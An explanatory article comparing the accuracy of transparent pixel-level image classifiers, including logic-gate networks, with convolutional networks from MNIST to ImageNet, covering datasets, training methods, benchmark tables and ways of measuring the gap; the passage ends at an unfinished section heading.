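# How the accuracy gap of transparent pixel-level classifiers grows from MNIST to ImageNet

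## The datasets and the kinds of classifier compared

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" for a scanned digit or "frog" for a photograph. Most classifiers in use today are deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of learned numbers, and it is hard to say what any one of those numbers is for. A transparent pixel-level classifier instead computes its label from the raw pixel values using operations that a person could write down in full and inspect, with no learned, opaque feature extractor.

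Transparent pixel-level classifiers do well on handwritten digits and poorly on photographs. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, built one entirely out of logic gates. It correctly labels more than 98% of the test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, but only about 62% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. Even digits are harder to recognize in photographs. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, considered recognizing handwritten digits a virtually solved problem for practical purposes, and recognizing characters in photographs far more difficult.

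The claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy can hold on one dataset and fail on another. An interpretable model's success on centred digits is weak evidence that such models will succeed on photographs until someone works out which properties of the digits made it possible.

### The datasets

The comparison runs over nine datasets, from centred black-and-white characters to full-size photographs.

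| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | Colour | Classes | Training images | How the object sits in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | Grey | 10 | 60,000 | One digit, scaled to a standard size and centred on a blank field |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | Grey | 10 | 60,000 | One garment, shoe or bag, trimmed and centred on a blank field |
| EMNIST (Balanced) | 28 × 28 | Grey | 47 | 112,800 | One letter or digit, centred with a 2-pixel border |
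| SVHN | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 | 73,257 | One digit at the centre of a street photograph, often with distractors at the sides |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 | 50,000 | Small web photograph, background included |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | Colour | 100 | 50,000 | As CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | Colour | 200 | 100,000 | Reduced ImageNet photograph |
| Downsampled ImageNet | 16 × 16, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 | Colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | Whole ImageNet photograph, squeezed into a square |
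| ImageNet | Varies; usual crop 224 × 224 | Colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | Photograph with background; the object fills about 36% of the area in the average class |

In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues assembled MNIST from handwriting released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Census workers had written one part and high-school students the other, and the team mixed the two so that the training and test images would come from the same distribution. Two later datasets copy the MNIST format, so the same program can run on all three. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) shrinks front-view product photographs from the retailer Zalando, leaving out white products, which barely stand out from the pale background. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) returns to the NIST handwriting and adds letters. Its Balanced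 version merges upper and lower case for fifteen letters that look alike in both. A larger version keeps all 62 characters apart and has 697,932 training images.

The Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN), introduced by Netzer and colleagues, is the nearest equivalent of MNIST in photographs. It has the same ten labels and each crop centres on one digit, but many crops also contain distractors at the sides, as Hugging Face notes. Stanford University's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* offers another 531,131 somewhat easier digits for training, so published SVHN results may come from models trained on very different amounts of data.

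CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny web images. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists ten classes of animals and vehicles for CIFAR-10 and a hundred more varied classes for CIFAR-100. Both have 50,000 training images, which gives 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10 and 500 per class in CIFAR-100.

"ImageNet" usually means the 1,000-class subset used for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from search engines and paid online workers to check that each one contained the named object. They encouraged the workers to accept images regardless of clutter, hidden parts or the number of objects. Some classes are very similar, including 120 breeds of dog. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*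 (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced the small copies, which keep every image and class. Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, has only 200 of the classes, with 500 training images for each.

Few pairs of rows in the table differ in only one property. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, and CIFAR-10 images are only four pixels wider and taller, but the two datasets also differ in colour, background and the variety within each class. The three sizes of downsampled ImageNet come closest to a clean comparison because they contain the same photographs with the same labels.

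### From pixels to a label

To a program, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale MNIST digit has 784 (28 × 28), one per pixel. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072, because each of its 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value.

The linear classifier is the simplest way to turn such a list into a label. It has one template per class, a grid with one weight for each pixel. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by the weight at the same position, then sums the products and a constant, the bias. The class with the highest score is the label. LeCun and colleagues used digits of 20 × 20 pixels, so their ten templates and ten biases contained 4,010 numbers.

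A 3-by-3 image is small enough to work through by hand. The one in this example shows a slightly smudged vertical stroke, with pixel values from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. The classifier has only two templates, with made-up weights.

| Row | Image | Template for "1" | Template for "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.9, 0 | −1, 2, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 1.0, 0.2 | −1, 2, −1 | 1, −4, 1 |
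| Bottom | 0, 0.8, 0 | −1, 2, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |

For "1", the products are 2 × 0.9, 2 × 1.0, −1 × 0.2 and 2 × 0.8, which add up to 5.2. A bias of −1 brings the score to 4.2. For "0", the sum is 0.9 − 4.0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = −2.1, and a bias of 0.5 brings the score to −1.6. The label is therefore "1", which we can easily trace to the inked centre pixel, since it adds 2 to the score for "1" and subtracts 4 from the score for "0".

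A decision tree uses far fewer pixels. At the root, it compares one pixel with a threshold ("is the pixel in row 14, column 10 brighter than 0.5?") and branches left or right. The next node tests another pixel, and this continues until the path ends at a leaf, which has a label. For each node, training picks the pixel and threshold that best separate the classes among the training images that reach it. Xiao and colleagues tried trees with a maximum depth of 10, 50 and 100. A tree of depth 10 tests at most ten of the 784 pixels for any one image, although it can have up to 1,024 leaves.

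A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training step. It stores the training images and computes a new image's distance to each one by subtracting the two images pixel by pixel, squaring the differences and adding them up. The new image gets the most common label among the k closest training images. LeCun and colleagues used k = 3, and their program had to keep all 60,000 training digits in memory.

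### How a logic-gate network learns its gates

A logic-gate network works on bits, so the pixel values first have to become zeros and ones. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, set a grey pixel to 1 if its value exceeds one half. For colour images they apply three thresholds to each value, which turns an image's 3,072 values into 9,216 bits. Each gate in the first layer takes two of these bits and returns one, and each gate in a later layer takes two outputs of the previous layer. Sixteen functions turn two bits into one, including AND, OR and XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

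The wiring between gates is random and stays fixed, including in the later design of *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024). The network learns which of the sixteen functions to use at each gate. Trying every combination is infeasible, since even ten gates allow about a trillion. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, but a gate's output jumps between 0 and 1, so there is no such direction to follow.

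Petersen and colleagues get around this by making the gates soft during training. Signals may take any value from 0 to 1, and a smooth formula that agrees with the gate at 0 and 1 replaces each function: AND becomes ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Every gate then holds sixteen adjustable numbers w₁ to w₁₆. A softmax converts them into proportions that add up to 1,

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₁) + … + exp(w₁₆)),

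and the gate outputs the mixture p₁f₁(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b), where f₁ to f₁₆ are the sixteen smooth formulas. This mixture has a slope, so gradient descent can adjust the proportions. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) still describes this as the standard method.

After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest proportion. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls the network "soft" before this step and "discrete" after it, and the two can give different answers. For example, if a gate is 70% AND and 30% XOR and both inputs are 1, the soft gate returns 0.7, while the discrete gate, now a plain AND, returns 1. Many such shifts could add up to a wrong label. But Petersen and colleagues found that most gates settle almost entirely on one function, and on MNIST the step changed accuracy by less than 0.1%. Their published accuracies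 all come from the discrete network.

The last layer has many gates for each class, because a single bit per class would produce constant ties. With 1,000 output gates and ten classes, each class has 100 gates. The network counts the 1s in each group and picks the class with the largest count.

### Written down, or possible to follow

All four methods are transparent in the sense that every operation between pixel and label is recorded, but they differ greatly in how easily a person can follow those operations. Ten digit templates can be shown as small pictures on one page. A path through a shallow tree is a list of ten comparisons. With nearest neighbours, a person can look at the three closest images and judge the match, although nobody could examine all 47 million pixel values in the full MNIST training set.

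It is hard to decide whether a logic-gate network counts as transparent. The larger MNIST network of Petersen and colleagues has 384,000 gates. Four bits are enough to record which function a gate uses, so the complete list of functions is exact and takes up only 188 kilobytes. But a reader who checked one gate per second would need more than four days to get through it. Brändle and colleagues use a network of the same size, with six layers of 64,000 gates. Each output bit depends on at most 64 input bits through at most 63 gates, which a person could trace on paper. But with ten classes, each class score is the sum of 6,400 such bits. Because the wiring is random, a gate may also combine two pixels from opposite corners purely by chance.

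Petersen and colleagues argue for their networks on grounds of speed. They look inside a four-layer CIFAR-10 network and report how often each type of gate occurs in each layer. AND, OR and their negations are more common in the first layer, while XOR and its negation dominate the last. These frequencies describe the network but do not explain why a given photograph got the label "ship". They also mention earlier work that argued for the interpretability of logic networks in patient care, but that argument concerned small networks.

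Simpler models can also become too large for a person to follow. A linear classifier for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,528 weights per class, or about 150 million in total. The definition of a transparent pixel-level classifier therefore requires only that every operation be recorded and open to inspection. This is the weaker sense of "transparent", so good accuracy from a large gate network shows little about how well models that people can follow would perform.

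### Shallow models for comparison

Benchmark tables often list random forests, kernel support vector machines and multilayer perceptrons alongside the transparent methods. These shallow models are far simpler than modern deep networks, and they help to show how much accuracy a classifier gains by giving up a little transparency.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree grows from its own random sample of the training images and considers a random selection of pixels at each split. The largest forests that Xiao and colleagues tested had 100 trees. A reader can inspect every split, but no single chain of tests leads to the label. Gate networks have the same problem, since a class score depends on 6,400 bits, so excluding forests while including gate networks is partly a convention.

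A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. If the boundary is linear in the pixel values, the result is another template. The kernel version in effect gives the images new coordinates first. LeCun and colleagues illustrate this with a plot in which x² + y² replaces y. No straight line can separate points inside a circle from points outside it, but a threshold on x² + y² can. The kernel version scores an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to selected training images, and in general there is no grid of pixel weights to look at.

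A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more layers of hidden units between the pixels and the label. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a template score over all the pixels and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the next layer takes the results as its input. The best MLP of LeCun and colleagues had 300 hidden units and about 123,300 weights. All of this arithmetic can be written down too, but the label depends on 300 learned quantities with no stated meaning, each of which mixes every pixel in the image. A bit inside a gate network has no stated meaning either, but it expands into an exact true-or-false formula over a limited number of pixels. An MLP also has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it could learn the task just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way.

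### Convolutional networks

The convolutional network does build in that notion, and it is the usual reference model, the black-box network with which researchers compare a transparent classifier. Each unit in its first layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group use the same weights at different positions. The group therefore acts as a small filter that slides across the image and marks where a feature, such as a short edge, occurs. LeCun and colleagues follow each filtering layer with one that averages neighbouring results and lowers the resolution, so a small shift of the digit affects the output less. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones and respond to larger and more complex shapes. Because the weights are shared, LeNet 1, one of their early convolutional networks, needed only about 3,000 free parameters, fewer than the 4,010 of their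 linear classifier. The networks for photographs are much bigger. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained convolutional networks with up to 37.6 million parameters on downsampled ImageNet.

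## How large the gap is on each dataset, and how it is measured

The accuracy gap is the reference model's test accuracy minus the transparent classifier's accuracy on the same dataset. Measured against convolutional networks, the gap for a flat logic-gate network, one without convolutional layers, is about 1 percentage point on MNIST, 42 on CIFAR-10 and 53 on CIFAR-100. These figures depend heavily on the choice of reference model. The CIFAR-10 gap disappears when the reference is a multilayer perceptron from the same study as the gate network.

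### Test accuracy on each dataset

The table below combines results from several teams, because no team ran every method on every dataset. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* (2022) provides the linear results for small colour photographs and accuracies for many convolutional networks. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on four of the datasets. The figure for ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels is from *Collegial Ensembles* (2020), for a Wide ResNet, a wider network of the same family.

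All the reference models in the table learned only from the dataset's own training images, although some teams added altered copies, such as shifted or mirrored versions.

| Dataset | Classifier | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Training images | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear | 91.6 | 7.5 | 60,000, slant removed | LeCun and colleagues, 1995 |
| MNIST | Decision tree | 88.6 | 10.5 | 60,000 | Xiao and colleagues, 2017 |
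| MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 97.6 | 1.5 | 60,000, slant removed | LeCun and colleagues, 1995 |
| MNIST | Flat logic gates | 97.8 | 1.3 | 48,000 | Brändle and colleagues, 2025 |
| MNIST | Reference: LeNet 5 | 99.1 | | 60,000 plus altered copies | LeCun and colleagues, 1995 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear | 84.2 | 3.5 | 60,000 | Xiao and colleagues, 2017 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Decision tree | 79.8 | 7.9 | 60,000 | Xiao and colleagues, 2017 |
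| Fashion-MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 85.4 | 2.3 | 60,000 | Xiao and colleagues, 2017 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flat logic gates | 78.4 | 9.3 | 48,000 | Brändle and colleagues, 2025 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Reference: LeNet-5 | 87.7 | | 60,000 | *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, 2022 |
| SVHN | Linear | 24.7 | 72.6 | 73,257 | *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, 2022 |
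| SVHN | Reference: ResNet-18 | 97.3 | | 73,257 | *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, 2022 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 41.0 | 52.2 | 50,000 | *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, 2022 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat logic gates | 50.9 | 42.3 | Up to 50,000 | Brändle and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reference: ResNet-18 | 93.2 | | 50,000 plus altered copies | Bachmann and colleagues, 2023 |
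| CIFAR-100 | Flat logic gates | 22.5 | 53.1 | Up to 50,000 | Brändle and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-100 | Reference: ResNet-18 | 75.6 | | 50,000 plus altered copies | Bachmann and colleagues, 2023 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reference: ResNet-18 | 68.9 | | 100,000 plus altered copies | Bachmann and colleagues, 2023 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Reference: Wide ResNet | 59.0 | | 1,281,167 | *Collegial Ensembles*, 2020 |
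| ImageNet, full size | Linear | None found | | | |
| ImageNet, full size | Reference: ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | | 1,281,167 | *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, 2022 |

For its linear results on SVHN and CIFAR-10, *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* first compresses each colour image from 3,072 values to 300 principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of pixel values, chosen to keep as much of the variation between images as possible. The classifier then takes weighted sums of these components, which are also weighted sums of pixels, so it still amounts to one template per class. Each template has fewer free weights than an ordinary one, but using more or fewer components gave similar results, so the compression probably reduces accuracy only slightly.

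On CIFAR-10, this linear classifier correctly labels 42.1% of its training images, about the same as its 41.0% on the test images. Because it cannot fit even its training images, more photographs of the same kind would probably not help much. In the same study, ResNet-18 correctly labels all of the training images and 95.4% of the test images. On SVHN, the linear classifier correctly labels 28.5% of the training images and 24.7% of the test images, although the ten labels are the same as in MNIST.

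Small differences on MNIST are hard to interpret because reported accuracy for the same method can vary between papers. With a single nearest neighbour on pixel values, *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports 97.5%, close to the 97.6% from LeCun and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues got only 95% to 96% with their best nearest-neighbour setting. That spread is larger than the 1.5-point gap in the table.

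LeNet-5 is a weak reference on Fashion-MNIST, so comparing against it understates the gaps there. A kernel support vector machine tested by Xiao and colleagues reached 89.7%, two points above LeNet-5. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* lists the best published accuracy as 96.9% for Fashion-MNIST and 99.9% for MNIST. Against those records, the linear classifier's gap is 12.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and 8.3 on MNIST, so Fashion-MNIST is the harder dataset for it.

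### The missing results for ImageNet

Brändle and colleagues trained flat gate networks on ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, with 256,000 gates per layer and up to 1,000 classes. The best gate network comes close to an MLP with three layers of 512 units for up to 100 classes, but falls behind it with more classes. Doubling the number of gates per layer made no significant difference. The results were published only as curves, which are too imprecise for calculating the gap.

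There seems to be no published accuracy for a linear classifier on raw pixels for full-size ImageNet. The closest result, which is easy to mistake for one, comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each stage of a trained ResNet-50 to measure how easily the classes could be separated at that depth. They also fitted one to the network's input, a 224 × 224 pixel colour image, and it got 99% of the labels wrong.

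However, that classifier's only inputs were the average red, green and blue of each photograph. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image to keep the number of weights manageable, so the classifier did not have one weight per pixel. Its accuracy of about 1% is ten times what guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes, which suggests that average colour carries a little information about the label. We cannot estimate from this how well a full pixel template would do. We cannot estimate it from the 41% on CIFAR-10 either, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and much larger images.

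### The choice of reference model

Brändle and colleagues compared their gate networks with MLPs that had three hidden layers. On the two CIFAR datasets, they trained both kinds of model on the same thresholded bits. On the grey datasets, they trained both on the original grey values, then tested them separately on bits and on grey values. In the grey-value tests, the gate networks kept their soft formulas, so they were not true logic circuits.

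| Dataset | Gates, bits (%) | Largest MLP, bits (%) | Soft gates, grey values (%) | Largest MLP, grey values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| EMNIST (Balanced) | 80.3 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.9 | 49.9 | | |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5 | 22.8 | | |

With bits as input, the gate network and the MLP are never more than about a point apart. The gate network leads by one point on CIFAR-10, but its own three training runs vary by about as much, so the accuracy gap there is roughly zero if the MLP is the reference model. Both models are more than 40 points behind ResNet-18, however, so their similar accuracy mostly shows that this MLP classifies photographs poorly.

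The Fashion-MNIST row shows that accuracy depends on the input as well as the model. A single threshold turns a grey coat into something close to a silhouette, and it lowers both models' accuracy by more than 10 points. On MNIST, where most pixels are either ink or blank paper, the same threshold lowers accuracy by less than one point. The models were trained on grey values and tested on bits, but this mismatch probably explains little of the loss, because Brändle and colleagues found almost no difference in preliminary experiments between training on grey values and training on bits. Most of the gate network's shortfall against an ordinary MLP on Fashion-MNIST therefore probably comes from discarding the grey levels. This would also explain why a plain linear classifier, at 84.2%, beats a network of 384,000 gates on that dataset.

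MLPs can do much better than 49.9% on CIFAR-10. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues reached 58.8% by training MLPs on the full pixel values, without altered copies of the images. Bachmann and colleagues got 58.1% with a similar recipe. When they added randomly flipped, cropped and blended images and extended training from 100 passes over the data to 5,000, the same MLP reached 75.4%.

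Opaque classifiers can also score low. *Deep Transfer Learning with Ridge Regression* (2020) includes a kernel method that compares images by pixel distance. It scores 51.4% on CIFAR-10 and 21.8% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the gate network.

The next table keeps the gate network fixed at 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and changes only the reference model.

| Reference model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
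|---|---|---|
| MLP on the same bits, Brändle and colleagues | 49.9 | −1.0 |
| Kernel method on pixels, *Deep Transfer Learning with Ridge Regression* | 51.4 | 0.5 |
| MLP on full pixel values, Altıntaş and colleagues | 58.8 | 7.9 |
| MLP with altered copies and long training, Bachmann and colleagues | 75.4 | 24.5 |
| ResNet-18, Bachmann and colleagues | 93.2 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-18, *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* | 95.4 | 44.5 |

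A convolutional network can be a misleading reference if it was poorly trained. Kuzushiji-MNIST has ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. On this dataset, the LeNet-5 in *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* scores 92.7% after 15 passes over the training data. The flat gate network of Brändle and colleagues scores 95.1%, which would make the gap negative. But the 2022 paper also lists a published record of 99.2%, so convolutional networks can do better. The linear classifier scores only 67.9%, so centring each character on a blank background is not enough to make a dataset easy for a linear classifier.

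*Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a sophisticated model that was not built for images. The model, TabPFN v3, is a large neural network pretrained to fill in missing entries in tables. Each image became one row, with a column for every pixel value and a last column for the label. The network received thousands of labelled rows and filled in the labels of new ones without further training. Like an MLP, it had no information about which pixels were neighbours.

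TabPFN, an opaque and very recent model, shows the same pattern as the transparent ones. It reached 98.6% on MNIST with 20,000 labelled digits, but only 11.2% on 100 classes of Tiny ImageNet with 100 labelled photographs per class. By default, the program samples about half of the 12,288 pixel values in each photograph, but compressing all the values into 200 components added only about two percentage points. Nakerst and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's lack of built-in assumptions about space. The small number of photographs probably also contributed.

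### Training recipes and tuning

On Tiny ImageNet, the gap between ResNet-18 and the MLP of Bachmann and colleagues is 37.7 points when both are trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and 34.2 points when neither is. ResNet-18 scores 68.9% with augmentation and 43.1% without it, while the MLP scores 31.2% and 8.9%. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) quotes the 43.1% figure from another team. If only ResNet-18 has augmentation, the gap is 60 points.

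The main table's comparison is uneven because the gate networks trained without altered copies of the training images, while the CIFAR reference models trained with them. This may account for some of the 42-point gap on CIFAR-10. Brändle and colleagues note that many of their networks overfit, doing much better on the training images than on new ones, and altered copies are a common remedy for that. They instead tried switching off some of the output gates at random during training, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.9% to 53.0%. The linear classifier has less to gain from such remedies because it barely overfits on CIFAR-10.

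Accuracy also depends on tuning. During training, a gate network divides its class counts by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. The main table uses Brändle and colleagues' results at their default temperature of 10. With temperatures from 1 to 100, CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 37.8% to 54.7%. It rose to 55.6% when they gave each class a random binary code and chose the class whose code was closest to the network's output. Petersen and colleagues reached about 62% with networks whose last layer had up to 16 times as many gates, which is still 31 points below ResNet-18. Better tuning and more gates therefore shrink the CIFAR-10 gap, but it remains large. Convolutional gate networks reduce it further.

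### Reference models that learned from extra images

Many of the highest published accuracies come from models trained on far more than the dataset's own images. The best ImageNet results listed in *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* are at or just below 91%, compared with 79.3% for ResNeXt-101. They come from models with about 2 billion parameters. One team also trained on text from image captions, and another averaged the predictions of several large models.

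Bachmann and colleagues measured how much extra training images help one fixed design. They trained an MLP on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 12 million images in 11,000 classes, and then continued training it on each smaller dataset.

| Dataset | MLP, own training images only (%) | Same MLP design after ImageNet-21k (%) | ResNet-18, own training images only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
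| CIFAR-100 | 50.4 | 76.4 | 75.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31.2 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet | 31.7 | 38.7 | 69.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the extra images add 26 points to the MLP's accuracy, enough for it to overtake a ResNet-18 trained on only the 50,000 standard images. Measured against this MLP, the gate network's gap would be 27.9 points without the extra images and 53.9 points with them, even though the gate network and the MLP's design stay the same. A gap against a pretrained model therefore combines the effects of the extra data and the model. Only a reference trained on the same images as the gate network can isolate the model's effect.

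### Four units for the same gap

An improvement of one percentage point removes one error in fifty at 50% accuracy, but all the remaining errors at 99%. Researchers therefore use several units to compare accuracies, and the choice of unit can change how the datasets rank.

Let p be the transparent classifier's accuracy, q the reference model's accuracy, and K the number of classes, with both accuracies as fractions from 0 to 1.

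- **Percentage points:** 100 × (q − p). This is the number of additional test images, out of every hundred, that the reference model gets right.
- **Ratio of error rates:** (1 − p) / (1 − q). A ratio of 3 means that the transparent classifier makes three times as many mistakes.
- **Difference in log-odds:** ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p)). The odds are the number of correct answers per mistake, so an accuracy of 90% has odds of 9.
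- **Chance-adjusted accuracy:** (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), calculated for both models and then subtracted. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in accuracy can be a large change in performance. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) uses them to average the accuracies of 16 convolutional networks over 12 datasets of varying difficulty.

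The flat gate network has published accuracies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is the hardest dataset in the main table for which any transparent classifier has an exact figure. On MNIST, the gate network scores 97.84% and LeNet 5 scores 99.1%, a gap of 1.26 points. Their error rates are 2.16% and 0.9%, a ratio of 2.4. The odds of a correct classification are about 45 to 1 for the gate network and 110 to 1 for LeNet 5, a difference of 0.89 in natural log odds. Guessing would score 10%, so dividing the gap by the remaining 0.9 gives a chance-adjusted gap of 1.4 points. The same calculations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use ResNet-18 as the reference.

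| Unit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.3 | 42.3 | 53.1 |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.89 | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Chance-adjusted points | 1.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |

The gap is larger on both CIFAR datasets than on MNIST in all four units. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it grows in percentage points and chance-adjusted points, but the ratio of error rates falls by more than half and the difference in log-odds falls slightly.

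The error ratio falls because ResNet-18 also has a high error rate on CIFAR-100. It gets 24.4% of the test images wrong, so even a classifier that was always wrong would make only 4.1 times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 gets 6.8% wrong, the ratio could reach 14.7. An error ratio therefore tends to shrink on hard datasets, even when the transparent classifier is very inaccurate.

Log-odds avoid part of this problem. The difference in log-odds equals the logarithm of the error ratio plus the logarithm of q/p, the ratio of correct answers. On MNIST, the second term is close to zero because both models get nearly everything right. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 gets 3.4 times as many images right as the gate network, which offsets most of the fall in the error ratio.

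Adjusting for chance matters most when the number of classes changes. Random guessing gets 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. After the formula adjusts for this, the gap grows by 6.6 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, rather than 10.7.

The gate network's results stop at CIFAR-100, but the MLP of Bachmann and colleagues can extend the comparison to harder datasets. An MLP is not a transparent classifier, so its gaps only indicate how the units behave. Both the MLP and ResNet-18 were trained with data augmentation and without extra images.

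| Unit | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 17.8 | 25.2 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| Ratio of error rates | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Chance-adjusted points | 19.8 | 25.5 | 37.9 | 38.0 |

Again the gap grows at every step in percentage points and chance-adjusted points, but dips at CIFAR-100 in the other two units. The change from Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet is tiny in every unit, even though ImageNet has five times as many classes and about 13 times as many training images. Even this small change may be overstated, because the MLP used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, while ResNet-18 used them at their original resolution.

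The gap therefore widens steadily in percentage points as datasets get harder, with or without an adjustment for chance. In log-odds or error ratios, the evidence supports only a large increase from MNIST to CIFAR-10, with no clear trend after that.

### Ceilings and wrong labels

The gate network misclassifies 2.16% of MNIST images, so its accuracy gap there cannot exceed 2.16 points. This ceiling is one reason the percentage-point gap on MNIST is so small. Error ratios and log-odds have no such ceiling, but they are extremely sensitive to the choice of reference model when accuracy is near 100%.

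| Reference model on MNIST | Accuracy (%) | Points | Ratio of error rates | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* | 98.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| LeNet 5, LeCun and colleagues | 99.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| Published record as of 2022 | 99.91 | 2.1 | 24 | 3.20 |

The record MNIST accuracy of 99.91% means nine mistakes on 10,000 test digits. Three more mistakes would lower the error ratio from 24 to 18. Measured against this record, the MNIST gap is 3.20 in log-odds, larger than the CIFAR-10 gap of 2.58 against ResNet-18. This comparison overstates the MNIST gap relative to the CIFAR-10 gap, because ResNet-18 is an ordinary network rather than a record holder. Against the 2022 CIFAR-10 record of 99.5%, the gate network's gap is 5.26.

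Wrong labels in the test set have a similar effect, because they limit the accuracy that any classifier can legitimately reach. Before MNIST, LeCun and colleagues worked with digits that a program had cut out of handwritten postal codes. Bad cuts ruined about 2% of the test characters. Some 7s were left with only their vertical stroke, so they looked like 1s with the wrong label. The team kept these characters in the test set to stay objective and accepted that they limited the attainable accuracy.

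Wrong test labels distort error ratios and log-odds more than gaps in percentage points, especially on easy datasets, where they can make up a large share of the apparent mistakes. Suppose two classifiers have true error rates of 0.5% and 2%, a ratio of 4. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, the measured error rates become about 2.5% and 4%, and the ratio drops to 1.6, while the gap stays at about 1.5 percentage points.

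Relabelling the ImageNet test images can change a model's measured accuracy by several points. Bachmann and colleagues also tested their MLPs on ImageNet ReaL, which has new labels for these images. Their best pretrained MLP scored 51.5% with the original labels and 57.9% with the new ones.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of test images, but the gap between two classifiers may depend on it much less. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks* reports that ResNeXt-101 falls from 79.3% on the standard ImageNet test images to 67.5% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs with the same 1,000 classes. AlexNet, a much older convolutional network, falls from 56.6% to 43.5%. The gap between them goes from 22.7 points to 24.0, or from 1.08 to 0.99 in log-odds. Both are convolutional networks, so the gap for a transparent classifier might behave differently.

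## Why centred digits suit simple models

A linear classifier applies the same weight to a given pixel in every image. This works well if ink at that pixel usually indicates the same digits, but poorly if the position of the digits varies between images. It varies little in MNIST because preprocessing gave every digit roughly the same size and position.

### Preparing the digits

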